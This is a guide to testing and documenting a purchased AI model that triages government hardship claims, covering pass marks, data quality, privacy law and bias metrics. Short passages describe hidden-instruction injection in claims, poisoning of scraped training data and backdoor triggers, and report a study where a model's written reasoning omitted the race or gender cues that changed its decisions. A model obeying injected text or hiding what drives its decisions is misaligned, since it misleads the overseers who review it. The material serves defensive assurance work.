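The last two rows need adversarial testing, which is optional under the Australian standard. But if an agency's design document lists the threat and sets a pass mark, anyone reviewing the release will see when the result is missing. ETSI requires the design to withstand adversarial attacks but sets no maximum success rate for them, so the team has to choose one.

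The *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, an open software security community, follows the same order. It begins with a chapter on threat modelling, then sets out numbered tests, including one for indirect prompt injection and one for leaks of sensitive data. Citing those numbers in the design document makes it easier to trace a threat to its test.

### Choose the metrics and pass marks

Criterion 41 requires an agency to identify, assess and select suitable metrics. The note recommends several that complement each other, because a single metric "could lead to false confidence". It also tells agencies to work out which kind of error would do more harm. The hardship agency sets four pass marks and requires the system to meet all of them:

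| Measure | Pass mark | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | At most 5% of urgent claims | At most 200 urgent claims missed a year, instead of 320 |
| False-alarm rate | At most 10% of non-urgent claims | At most 3,600 false alarms a year |
| Gap in miss rate between language groups | At most 3 percentage points | If the lowest rate is 4%, no group may exceed 7% |
| Attack success rate for hidden instructions | At most 1% of attempts | At most 1 success in every 100 attempts by testers |

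At exactly these rates, the system would correctly mark 3,800 claims as urgent and wrongly mark another 3,600. Caseworkers would receive 7,400 marked claims a year, or about 30 per working day, and only about half would be urgent. If a false alarm takes ten minutes to check, checking all 3,600 would take 600 hours of staff time.

In return, 120 more people with urgent claims would reach a caseworker promptly. That is 30 false alarms, or five hours of checking, for each additional person. The comparison is incomplete until the agency measures how many false alarms its staff produce now. If they already wrongly mark 3,000 claims a year as urgent, the new system would add only 600.

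The agency can usually trade one type of error for the other. Many models produce a score, and the team chooses a cut-off above which the system marks a claim urgent. A lower cut-off catches more urgent claims but also causes more false alarms. If lowering it reduced the miss rate from 5% to 3% and raised the false-alarm rate from 10% to 15%, the system would miss 80 fewer urgent claims and produce 1,800 more false alarms. Those extra false alarms would take another 300 hours to handle.

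Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a delay causes and how many caseworkers are available. If there are too few, the marked claims would also form a queue and the benefit would shrink. Testing cannot settle this choice. The senior official responsible for the service should make it and record the reasons, rather than let the supplier decide by default through its product's settings.

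The attack success rate cannot be converted into a number of claims, because nobody knows how many claimants will try to cheat. The rate also needs an exact definition of success. Here an attempt succeeds if the model marks a claim correctly without the hidden instruction and changes the mark when testers add it.

### Common mistakes

If overall accuracy were the only measure, the agency could hardly tell whether the hardship system worked. A system that marked every claim "not urgent" would be useless, because it would miss all 4,000 urgent claims, but it would still be right 90% of the time. A system that exactly met the agency's first two targets would be right 90.5% of the time, only half a percentage point more.

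An overall miss rate can also hide a high miss rate in one group. Suppose 800 of the 4,000 urgent claims are in languages other than English. If the model missed 2.5% of the English claims (80) and 15% of the others (120), it would miss 200 in total, exactly the 5% target. Yet claimants writing in other languages would face a miss rate almost twice the present staff average. The 12.5-point gap between the two groups would exceed the 3-point limit.

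The face-matching system that UK police use to search about 19 million custody photographs is a similar case. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of independent tests reports that, when the right person was in the database, the system returned a match in more than 99% of searches. The same tests found that in some circumstances it was more likely to return wrong matches for certain demographic groups, which the match rate alone would not have revealed.

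The police case also shows what can happen when an organisation chooses a threshold after seeing the results. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month.

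That fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. The Home Office says that trained staff check every match, and it has bought a new algorithm. Even so, agreeing a limit on bias before the tests would have made clear whether the police could return to the lower threshold.

Teams sometimes have good reasons to change a pass mark, and the Digital Transformation Agency recommends reviewing metrics as a project progresses. The hardship agency might, for instance, have fewer caseworkers than it expected. It should then record the old figure, the new one, the reason and the person who approved the change, and test against the new figure with fresh data. If it raised the allowed miss rate to 6% only because the model had scored 5.8%, the pass mark would no longer measure whether the system was good enough.

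A third mistake is to list harms, or say that there are none, without linking them to tests. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, a record from November 2025, describes a tool that scans about 25,000 letters a day for signs of vulnerability, including financial hardship. During development, the team used the same documents to test the tool and to adjust its thresholds: at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two redacted real letters. After release, staff reviewed its output daily and adjusted the thresholds further.

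The record names suitable metrics but gives no results or pass marks for them. It also states that "No key risk was identified", although an obvious possible harm is that the tool misses a letter from someone at risk of suicide. The department's ordinary casework continues alongside the tool, which limits the damage from a miss. A stronger record would list that harm, set a maximum miss rate for each theme and report the result on letters the team had not used to adjust the thresholds.

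## Data: source, quality, representativeness and privacy

Before a team trains or tests a model, it has to establish where its data came from, whether the data are good enough and whether it can lawfully use them. The Digital Transformation Agency's standard covers this in Statements 13 to 19, which contain nine required criteria. The standard lets each agency decide what form its evidence takes, so the last column below suggests records that could show each criterion has been met.

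| Criterion | What the agency must do | Possible proof |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Create and collect the data and identify their purpose | A register of each dataset's source, sensitivity and use |
| 45 | Plan archiving and destruction | A schedule with a date or event for each copy |
| 48 | Set up processes for access, sharing, archiving and deletion | Access lists and deletion logs |
| 59 | Define quality criteria | Written limits, dated before the checks |
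| 62 | Check that the data meet the system's needs | Results, including the items that failed |
| 63 | Select data that suit the purpose | Reasons for using or rejecting each source |
| 67 | Measure how representative the data are | A comparison with live cases |
| 68 | Separate training data from validation and test data | The split and a search for overlaps |
| 69 | Manage bias in the data | The gaps and the team's response to each |

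The hardship agency has gathered 5,000 past claims, of which 500 are urgent. Because it is buying its model, it won't train on them. Staff will use some to write and compare instructions for the model, and keep the rest for testing.

The agency would face a stricter rule if it later turned the system into an agent. The Digital Transformation Agency bars agencies from taking an agent beyond early design or experiments until they have confirmed data quality, governance and security, and judged that all three suit the agent's level of autonomy.

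### Purpose and origin

The note to Criterion 44 advises agencies to identify how they will use and store data at each stage, and what limits came with any consent. The note covers more than training data, so the hardship agency's register should also list the example claims in the model's instructions, the eligibility guidance the model uses, and the live claims.

Criterion 46, on mapping the data supply chain and tracing changes, is only a recommendation. ETSI is stricter about public training data, requiring developers to document how they obtained the data, where the data came from and how the model uses them. This requirement addresses data poisoning, which developers are likely to discover only after training, if at all. By then the source web page may have changed, so ETSI recommends recording at least the source, such as the page's address, and the date and time of collection.

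Suppose a tenants' website offers template letters, and its owner finds that an intruder altered them between 3 and 9 March. A developer that copied the letters on 1 March can rule out this attack. One that copied them on 5 March has to examine its copy and may have to retrain its model. A developer that didn't record when it copied them must treat every model trained on that site as suspect.

### Quality, labels and separation

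The Digital Transformation Agency points to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' framework for quality criteria, whose seven dimensions include relevance, timeliness and accuracy. The hardship agency could require that software extract readable text from 99% of uploaded documents and that every claim be from the past two years. The checks under Criterion 62 then test the data against those limits and look for faults such as missing fields and impossible dates.

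Cleaning data can introduce bias. If text extraction fails mostly on documents in other scripts, deleting the failed records removes claimants the agency most needs to include. The agency should count deletions by language and repair records where it can.

Labels need the same care because staff miss 8% of urgent claims. If the agency used their past decisions as the correct answers, about 40 of the 500 urgent claims would be mislabeled. A perfect model would then appear to raise 40 false alarms, and a model that copied the staff's mistakes would score 100%.

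Criterion 61 recommends quality control for labels. Its note suggests that several people label the same items independently and experts spot-check the result. Two experienced caseworkers could label each hardship claim without seeing the old mark or each other's answer. If they agree on 94% of claims, a senior colleague decides the other 300.

Raw agreement overstates how consistently the labellers judge urgency, because most claims are not urgent. Two people who each marked a random 10% as urgent would still agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the labellers achieved. Here they agreed on 94% of claims, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A low kappa often means that the definition of "urgent" needs work. According to the note, agencies should also consider harm to labellers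 who read distressing material, as these caseworkers would.

The split under Criterion 68 is harder to make when items are related. One person may claim several times, and a charity may give hundreds of people the same template letter. If related claims fall on both sides of the split, the test partly measures how well the team fitted its instructions to familiar text. The agency should keep all of a person's claims on the same side, and do the same with each set of near-identical letters.

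### China's sampling rules

The Australian criteria contain no numerical limits for data. The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the standard numbered GB/T 45654-2025, sets them for generative AI services:

| Check | Sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before collection | Random, with no fixed size | Do not collect if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
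| Each source, after collection | Random, with no fixed size | Do not train on it if more than 5% is illegal or harmful |
| Training data, by hand | At least 4,000 items of each data type | At least 96% must pass |
| Training data, by software | At least 10% of each data type | At least 98% must pass |

A source can be a website domain, a data supplier or an open-source dataset. The data types are text, images, audio and video, so a provider that trains on all four must make at least 16,000 checks by hand. The main text sets the 5% limits as requirements. The 96% and 98% thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods for assessment, and the data must meet both.

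Providers must also filter all training data before use. Unfiltered data from sources at the 5% limit would fail the manual check, so filtering would have to remove at least about a fifth of the bad items. The standard gives no reason for setting a higher pass mark for the software check, but a plausible one is that keyword lists and classifiers miss some bad items, so a clean result from them is weaker evidence.

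"Illegal or harmful" covers 29 types of content, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system, pornography, discrimination, and breaches of copyright or privacy. An agency elsewhere could use the sampling method but would need its own definition of a failed item.

Assessors sample the paperwork too:

- **Source checks, open-source datasets and purchases:** at least 10% of the records of each. Purchases need a contract and the seller's commitments on source, quality and safety, with supporting evidence. Without those commitments, the provider may not use the data.
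- **Data the provider collected itself:** at least 1,000 items, each with a record such as a timestamp and source. Assessors check a further 100 for material whose owners had forbidden collection.
- **Users' inputs:** at least 10% or 1,000 items, each with a record of the user's authorisation.

Assessors examine at least 1,000 items, or 10%, of the data that the provider knows contain personal information. They draw a second sample of the same size from data containing sensitive personal information, which requires each person's separate consent. They then draw two samples of at least 4,000 items each from all the training data, one to look for personal information and the other to look for sensitive personal information. These last two samples can reveal personal data that the provider overlooked.

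Under the appendix, every item containing personal information needs consent or another legal ground, and one failure makes the result non-compliant. The main text is worded more strictly, requiring both consent and compliance with other legal conditions. A provider without consent should confirm its legal ground before relying on the appendix.

Fixed samples let a second assessor repeat the check, but they often miss rare items. If 100 of 10 million documents are poisoned, a random sample of 4,000 has about a 4% chance of including at least one. The percentages are also little help in judging whether the data are accurate or represent the people a system will serve. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes in a note to the English translation that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition in China's AI industry.

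### Representativeness: collecting the missing claims

Claims in languages other than English make up 20% of the hardship agency's live claims but only 8% of its dataset. The dataset therefore has 400 of them, when a proportionate share would be 1,000. About one in ten is urgent, so the dataset has about 40 urgent claims in this group instead of 100.

Criterion 67 requires the agency to measure this gap, and Criterion 69 to manage the bias it may cause. The first step is to find the reason for the gap. If many people who need an interpreter claim by phone but the team sampled only online forms, a larger sample of online forms would reproduce the gap.

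The agency could draw a random sample of 2,000 more past claims in other languages, including phone claims. That is a quarter of the 8,000 it receives each year, and about 200 would be urgent. Choosing only claims that staff had marked urgent would be quicker, but would leave out urgent claims they missed, which may be the hardest. If two caseworkers each spend five minutes on every claim, labelling will take about 333 hours in total. The agency should keep all 2,000 for the final test and use the original 400 to develop its instructions.

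Reweighting, which takes less work, counts each non-English claim 2.5 times (20 ÷ 8) and each English claim about 0.87 times (80 ÷ 92), so that the proportions match live use. Suppose the model misses 23 of the 460 urgent English claims (5%) and 6 of the 40 urgent non-English claims (15%). The raw miss rate is 29 out of 500, or 5.8%. Reweighting raises it to 7%, which is a better estimate of the overall rate in live use.

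But the 15% still comes from six missed claims. Its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with the result, runs from about 6% to 30%. Counting each claim 2.5 times cannot narrow that range, because it adds no observations. With 30 misses among 200 urgent claims, the range would be about 10% to 21%.

Reweighting training data has a similar weakness. Giving 40 examples more weight teaches a model nothing about a kind of document or hardship that none of them contains. The Digital Transformation Agency lists synthetic data as another way to fill gaps, which here could mean machine-translating English claims. The translations would be useful for early trials, but they would not contain the documents, spelling or turns of phrase that real claimants use.

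Once the agency has the extra claims, 2,400 of its 7,000 (34%) will be in other languages. It should then weight the claims when calculating the overall miss rate, and report each group's rate separately, unweighted. Even 200 urgent claims may be too few to assess individual languages. If a tenth are in Arabic, the agency will have only 20 with which to judge how the model treats Arabic speakers.

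### Privacy in sequence

The Privacy Act 1988 applies to Australian government agencies that use personal information to train, test or run AI, according to the *Guidance on privacy and developing and training generative AI models* from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the country's privacy regulator.

The agencies' privacy code (Federal Register of Legislation, 2017) requires a privacy impact assessment for every high privacy risk project. A project may count as high risk if it handles personal information in a new or changed way that is likely to affect people's privacy significantly, as the hardship system probably does. The assessment identifies those effects and recommends ways to reduce them (OAIC, *When do agencies need to conduct a privacy impact assessment*).

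An agency can choose whether to publish its privacy impact assessment for a project. But since July 2018 it has had to keep a register of its assessments and publish a version of the register online, as the OAIC's *Privacy impact assessment register assessment program* reports. An outsider can therefore check whether the agency has listed an assessment for the project.

The agency first needs a **lawful basis** for testing an AI system with the claims, because it collected the claims to decide them and testing is a secondary purpose. OAIC also counts removing people's identities from data as a secondary use, so the agency needs this basis even if it deletes names before testing.

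The agency then **minimises** the data. It can remove names, addresses and account numbers, which the model doesn't need to judge urgency. Free text is harder to anonymise, because a claimant's account of losing a job and a home may identify that person to a neighbour. The agency also has to keep each claim's language to test for bias. It can store that field separately under a random code and let only the people who analyse bias link it to the claims.

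The secondary use also needs consent or another ground. Valid consent is informed, voluntary, current and specific, and comes from someone with the capacity to give it. A person who needs money for food may fear that refusing will delay the claim, so the agency should ask for consent separately and explain that the answer will not affect the claim.

Another ground is that claimants would reasonably expect the use and that it relates to the original purpose. For sensitive information, such as the health details in many hardship claims, the use must relate directly to that purpose. Testing a tool that orders these claims is closely related to deciding them. Showing that past claimants expected it is harder, and OAIC warns that changing the privacy policy later will generally not be enough.

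The OAIC gives the example of a bank that wants to use old customer queries to fine-tune a chatbot. The bank first considers whether it can remove people's identities from the queries. If it can't, it tells current and former customers about the plan and lets them opt out. The hardship agency could do the same, but it should count opt-outs by language, because opt-outs could make its dataset less representative.

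ETSI requires developers and operators to protect training and test data from unauthorised access. Training data not based on public sources may be present only in training and development environments. If the hardship agency sends old claims to its supplier's model, the claims leave the agency's systems, so the contract should forbid the supplier to keep them or train on them.

Finally, the agency checks that test data do not expose real people. Reviewers could search a random sample of 300 claims for names that the software failed to remove. If they find none, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of claims contain one, but 1% of 5,000 is still 50 people. The dataset is small enough for the agency to check every claim instead. The agency should also use invented claims as examples in the model's instructions, because text in the instructions can appear in outputs. Adversarial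 testers later try to extract this text.

The OAIC's *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) states that from 10 December 2026, privacy policies must also describe certain uses of personal information in automated decision-making. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty covers programs that make a decision, or do something "substantially and directly related" to one, if the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. It applies even if the agency collected the information before that date.

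Changing the order of the queue may or may not meet this test, since a caseworker still decides each claim. But a late payment could cause someone to lose their home, so disclosure is the safer choice. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* lists what to disclose: the kinds of personal information used, the kinds of decisions that programs make alone, and the kinds they contribute to. The register under Criterion 44 should already contain most of this.

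### Retention and deletion

Criteria 45 and 48 require a plan for archiving and destroying data and a process for carrying it out. Deleting data early helps protect privacy, but an auditor may need the test claims to repeat a result, and Australian information management law limits what agencies may destroy.

The hardship agency could delete all working copies of the test set when testing ends, but keep one locked copy while the tested version is in service and for a fixed period afterwards. The log should cover backups and anything the supplier holds. If the agency fine-tuned a model on the claims, deleting the files would not remove what the model had learned from them, so the plan would also have to cover the model.

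### When the agency cannot inspect the training data

The hardship agency cannot access the original training data of the model it bought. Under the note to Criterion 44, agencies should identify the risks in the data behind off-the-shelf models, but the note gives them no right to see those data.

As with the letter-sorting system, tests on the agency's own cases can replace only part of this evidence. The agency can measure how many urgent Arabic claims the model misses, but it depends on documents and contract terms to learn whether the supplier collected its data lawfully.

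OAIC recommends that developers who obtain datasets from others seek similar terms: a contractual assurance that the collection and disclosure comply with the Privacy Act, information about the sources, and copies of the notices given to the people concerned. A model buyer can ask for the same. Under the stricter Chinese rule, a provider must not use purchased data if it cannot get such commitments.

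Whether the agency buys or builds the model, its own data must meet the same rules. The 5,000 claims, the examples in the instructions and the eligibility guidance all need a source, a purpose, quality checks and a lawful basis.

### NIST's draft templates

A common format would make suppliers' answers easier to compare. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026), in *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, a NIST draft from July 2026, propose voluntary templates for datasets and models. The basic dataset template has seven main fields, and only the one that identifies the dataset is required. A stricter "default profile" adds detail. The hardship agency could complete part of it like this:

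| Field | Status in the default profile | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Required | Past hardship claims with urgency labels |
| Data sources | Recommended | Random samples of online and phone claims, with dates |
| Sensitive data | Required if the dataset is known to contain personally identifiable information | Health details remain; the team removed names and account numbers |
| Annotators | Recommended | Two caseworkers per claim; 94% agreement, kappa 0.67 |
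| Dataset splits | Optional | The 2,000 added claims are for the final test only |
| Limitations | Recommended if not obvious to users | About 240 urgent claims in other languages, with few in any single one |
| Data validation | Required if the dataset has a defined use | Results of quality checks; language shares compared with live claims |

The word "known" weakens the field on sensitive data, because a provider that never looked for personal information has nothing to declare. The model profile has the same documentation requirements for training datasets, but relaxes them when the model's provider does not have the information or cannot reveal it. This is a larger gap, because a supplier could conform while leaving out the facts that a buyer most needs. The hardship agency should ask which profile the supplier followed, which fields it left empty and why.

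NIST took comments until 16 September 2026 and describes the next version as "possibly final". It then plans to submit the text to a standards organisation as a proposal for a voluntary standard, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

The templates do not cover whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation practice at that level less mature and leave it to future work. CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance* reports that the Center, a US digital rights group, has criticised this exclusion because many serious risks arise from how components interact. In the hardship system, a fault in text extraction could hide an eviction date from a model that would otherwise have marked the claim urgent. The agency therefore needs its own record of the extraction software, instructions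 and filters, with version numbers, alongside the templates.

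## Training: choosing or adapting a model and checking it for bias

At the training stage, a team settles on the version of the model that will go to formal testing. An agency that buys a model avoids most of the computation, but it still has to choose the model, adapt it to the task and check it for bias. The Digital Transformation Agency covers this work in Statements 20 to 25.

### Choose a model

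Criterion 79 requires an agency to set criteria for assessing the model. The note suggests including the tolerance for errors, the error rate of people doing similar work, and whether the agency can legally use the model for the intended purpose. The hardship agency already has its four pass marks and its staff's 8% miss rate. For a pre-trained model, the note to Criterion 81 adds a cybersecurity assessment and a check of whether the agency has the skills to configure the model.

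Criterion 88 recommends comparing several models and recording the reasons for the choice, such as one model being the simplest or the most effective. Suppose a small model misses 4.5% of urgent claims and a large one misses 3.8%, both within the 5% limit. The agency could choose the small one for cost and speed, but it chooses the large one because that model would miss 28 fewer urgent claims a year.

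The Digital Transformation Agency requires an agent's type, model and technology to suit its use case (AGT.5.1). It recommends weighing capability against cost, speed, privacy and dependence on one vendor (AGT.5.2). Larger models are better at following complex, loosely written instructions, while smaller ones need carefully structured prompts to produce similar results.

### Adapt the model to the task

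Criterion 82 covers the main ways of adapting a model:

| Method | What changes | Use in the hardship system | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The instructions | Define "urgent" and give invented examples | Small changes in wording can alter the marks |
| Grounding | The documents that the model receives | Supply the current eligibility guidance | An outdated document can produce wrong marks |
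| Filtering | What enters or leaves the model | Catch damaged files and invalid outputs | The filter may stop genuine claims |
| Fine-tuning | The model's parameters | Train on labelled past claims | The agency takes on the duties of the data and train stages |

If the eligibility rules change, the agency can replace the guidance document without retraining the model. The agency should also confirm that the supplier's model does not keep learning from live claims. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that continuous learning makes a model more vulnerable to data poisoning, while a model trained only before release is more likely to become outdated.

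### Decide when the system should give no answer

Criterion 80 requires an agency to identify when the system should not give an output, such as when confidence is low or the input is ambiguous. The hardship system should not judge a claim if the software cannot read an uploaded document. The agency sends these claims to a caseworker the same day and, in its tests, counts them as marked urgent. An unnecessary refusal then counts as a false alarm, so a model cannot meet the targets by declining every difficult claim.

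The Standardization Administration of China requires assessors to test a model with at least 300 questions it should refuse and at least 300 it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer.

### Control the process

ETSI requires developers to create dedicated environments for development and tuning, and to give each user only the access they need. China's standard requires providers to separate the training environment from the one that runs the live model. They can use separate servers, or separate virtual networks on shared hardware.

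Criterion 90 requires version control for models. According to the note, this can cover the datasets, algorithm, settings and tools, and agencies should set up a way to restore earlier models. In the hardship system, the instructions will probably change more often than the model, so the record has to include them. ETSI recommends that developers log changes to prompts. For AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency suggests that staff log, approve and version prompts and be able to reverse any change.

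One entry in the hardship agency's record might list model version 3.2, instructions version 14, the eligibility guidance of 1 May, text-extraction software version 2.8 and the cut-off score. If misses rise after the agency switches to version 15 of the instructions, it can restore the whole combination its testers approved.

ETSI also requires developers to publish cryptographic hashes for model components that they make available to others. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An organisation that downloads a model can use the hash to check that it has the genuine version. The hardship agency uses its model over a network, so it has no file to check, but it can run the same 200 claims every week and investigate if the marks change.

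China's standard requires regular security audits of the development framework, code and other components. Providers must also inspect their models regularly for backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, such as a phrase that makes the model mark any claim urgent. Ordinary accuracy tests will probably miss it, because genuine claims are unlikely to contain the phrase.

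Assessors look for a documented method and records of the inspections and any repairs. The standard does not set a method or detection rate, so a provider could pass with a weak inspection. A buyer should therefore ask how the supplier looked for backdoors and which version it inspected.

### Three ways to define bias

Criterion 86 requires an agency to evaluate the model for bias, and to implement and test ways of reducing it. It does not specify a measure of bias or a limit on it, and a model can pass by one common measure and fail by another.

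In the formulas below, A is the claimant's group, Y = 1 means the claim is truly urgent, and Ŷ = 1 means the model marks it urgent. The vertical bar means "given that".

- **Demographic parity** holds when the model marks the same share of claims in each group: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). It detects a difference in how often groups receive the mark, whether or not the marks are correct.
- **Equalised odds** holds when the groups have the same error rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for both y = 1 and y = 0. With y = 1 it detects a gap in misses, and with y = 0 a gap in false alarms.
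- **Counterfactual fairness** holds when a person's result would have been the same had they belonged to another group: P(Ŷ(A←a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←b) = 1 | X = x, A = a). Here X is the content of the claim, and A←b means "if the claimant had belonged to group b". It detects an effect of group membership on individuals that averages can hide.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalised odds and a looser version that compares only how often the model recognises true cases. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) points out that the looser version suits situations where missed cases matter more than false alarms. The hardship agency uses a form of this version that tolerates a gap in miss rates of up to three percentage points.

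Counterfactual fairness is the hardest to test because it needs a causal model of how group membership affects everything else in a claim. A simpler test is to take an English claim marked urgent, translate it into Arabic, and see whether the mark changes. But an Arabic speaker might also have submitted different documents or used an interpreter, and translating the claim doesn't capture those differences.

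The comparison is harder still when a model writes free text. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method that measures how similar the answers are, and acknowledges that two different answers can both be appropriate.

Deleting the language field would not solve the problem, because the model can still read the claim. The Stanford MS&E 125 course notes *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* give the example of a model that has no information on race but has postcodes, which can correlate with race.

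### Why the first two definitions conflict

Suppose groups A and B each submit 1,000 claims, of which 100 are urgent in group A and 200 in group B. In both groups, a model recognises 95% of the urgent claims and wrongly marks 10% of the others as urgent, so it satisfies equalised odds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent claims marked | 95 of 100 | 190 of 200 |
| Non-urgent claims marked | 90 of 900 | 80 of 800 |
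| All claims marked | 185 (18.5%) | 270 (27%) |

Demographic parity fails by 8.5 percentage points. The agency could achieve it by removing 85 marks from claims in group B, but only 80 of that group's marks are false alarms, so at least five people in urgent need would lose theirs.

The conflict follows from algebra. If a share p of a group's claims are urgent, the model marks a share equal to p × (recognition rate) + (1 − p) × (false-alarm rate). When both groups have the same two rates, their marked shares differ by the difference in p multiplied by the difference between the two rates, here 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085. This gap disappears only if the groups have the same share of urgent claims, or if the model marks urgent and non-urgent claims equally often, which makes it useless.

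If 10% of claims in group A and 20% in group B should be marked, a perfect model would mark the two groups at different rates. Demographic parity, which requires equal rates, is therefore a poor target when the labels are sound and need differs between groups. But if the labels come from biased past decisions, a model with equal error rates can reproduce that bias, and a gap in marking rates is a reason to check the labels.

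### The hardship system fails

To compare versions of its instructions, the hardship agency labels another 6,000 past claims as validation data, with languages in the same proportions as in live use. It leaves the claims reserved for the final test untouched. The chosen version gives these results:

| | English | Other languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent claims missed | 14 of 480 (2.9%) | 9 of 120 (7.5%) | 4.6 points |
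| Non-urgent claims marked | 346 of 4,320 (8.0%) | 97 of 1,080 (9.0%) | 1.0 point |
| All claims marked | 812 of 4,800 (16.9%) | 208 of 1,200 (17.3%) | 0.4 points |

The system meets the overall targets, with a miss rate of 3.8% and a false-alarm rate of 8.2%, but it fails because the gap in miss rates between groups exceeds the 3-point limit. A team that checked only demographic parity, which compares how often each group received the mark, would have found almost no bias.

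The gap would have been within the limit with seven misses instead of nine, so testers also have to consider how much of the gap is due to chance. The agency should still look for a cause now. If the text-extraction software lost an eviction notice in four of the nine missed claims, the agency should fix the software before it adjusts the model.

### Compare the remedies

If a gap remains after repairs, the agency has four main options.

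The agency could fine-tune the model on more claims in other languages. Two caseworkers would need about 167 hours to label 1,000 of these claims, about 100 of which would be urgent. The agency would also need a lawful basis for training on the claims. The result of the fine-tuning is uncertain.

If the model produces a score, the agency could lower the cut-off for everyone. Suppose this reduced the misses to 10 in English and 6 in other languages. The gap would fall to 2.9 points, but if false alarms rose to 11%, the system would fail the false-alarm target instead.

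**Post-processing** adjusts the model's output by group, for example by lowering the cut-off only for claims in other languages. Suppose misses in that group fell from 9 to 6 and false alarms rose from 97 to 140. The gap in misses would be 2.1 points and the overall false-alarm rate 9%, so the system would pass. Over a year, about 20 more people in urgent need would get prompt attention, but there would be roughly 290 more false alarms, which would take 48 hours to check. The gap in false alarms would grow from 1 to 5 points, moving the model further from equalised odds on that error.

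Staff could review every unmarked claim in another language on the day it arrives. Reviewing about 6,600 claims at five minutes each would take 550 hours a year. If the reviewers missed 8% of urgent claims, as staff do now, they would find about 55 of the 60 that the model misses. The review would take about ten hours per person helped, compared with 2.4 for the separate cut-off. The model's own miss rates would stay the same, so it would still fail the 3-point limit unless the senior official approved a new pass mark for the model and reviewers together.

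The separate cut-off is the cheapest of these options but carries the greatest legal risk, because it treats claims differently by language, which can correlate closely with race. The Digital Transformation Agency accepts that measures favouring disadvantaged groups can be constructive, and suggests thresholds that agencies can adjust after deployment. The agency handling the claims still needs legal advice on anti-discrimination law before it uses a separate cut-off, and should record why the difference is justified.

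Full equalised odds can be harder to defend because it may require the system to choose some marks at random, or to perform worse for the group it serves better. If the hardship system missed eight more English claims, the gap would fall to 2.9 points without helping anyone, and the overall miss rate would rise to 5.2%. This is one reason to limit the overall miss rate as well as the gap.

Post-processing corrections may also stop working when the model or prompt changes. *RBCorr* (2026) tested corrections for a different problem, the tendency of language models to favour certain answers regardless of the question. Corrections fitted to one model or prompt worked on another in only 10.42% of cases. A cut-off chosen for version 14 of the instructions may be wrong for version 15, so the agency should check it after every change.

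### Do bias tests carry over to real use?

Many teams first try the easier remedy of telling the model to ignore race, gender and other personal characteristics. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this works in hiring. They gave commercial and open models résumés that differed only in details signalling race or gender, along with one of four anti-bias instructions. In a simple test, the instructions nearly eliminated the gap in interview rates.

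Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and location and a description of its culture. Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and favoured Black and female candidates.

Asking the three commercial models to reason step by step removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned these attributes. The Australian addendum recommends step-by-step prompting for agents partly because it increases transparency, but an agency should not treat the written reasoning as evidence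 that a decision was unbiased.

Altering the model's internal calculations was a more reliable fix. Karvonen and Marks identified patterns of activity associated with race and gender, and shifted them to a neutral midpoint whenever the model ran. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in every test. Scores on a general knowledge benchmark fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. This method requires access to the model's internals, which the hardship agency does not have.

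A later study, Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), found less bias in five newer models. Its 40,726 requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and the applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Newer models may have improved, but the study used minimal prompts, so it did not test the realistic details that caused the gaps in 2025.

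Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually detected an obvious test. When the same application appeared under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. They did the same when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the equal ranking may show only that the applications were otherwise identical. The hardship agency should therefore submit claims one at a time, as in live use, rather than alongside their translations.

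A supplier's benchmark score cannot replace this test, because the supplier could truthfully report only the one test on which its model looks best. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on ten leading models. Eight tests detected gender bias, but their rankings of the models agreed no better than chance (0.07 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement). Models mostly favoured women in tests that forced a choice, but tended to follow traditional stereotypes in open-ended writing.

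The hardship agency can get better evidence from its validation data, as long as it tests the model with the full instructions, eligibility guidance and document extraction that it will use live. If the agency adds an anti-bias instruction, it should measure the gap in miss rates both with and without that instruction.

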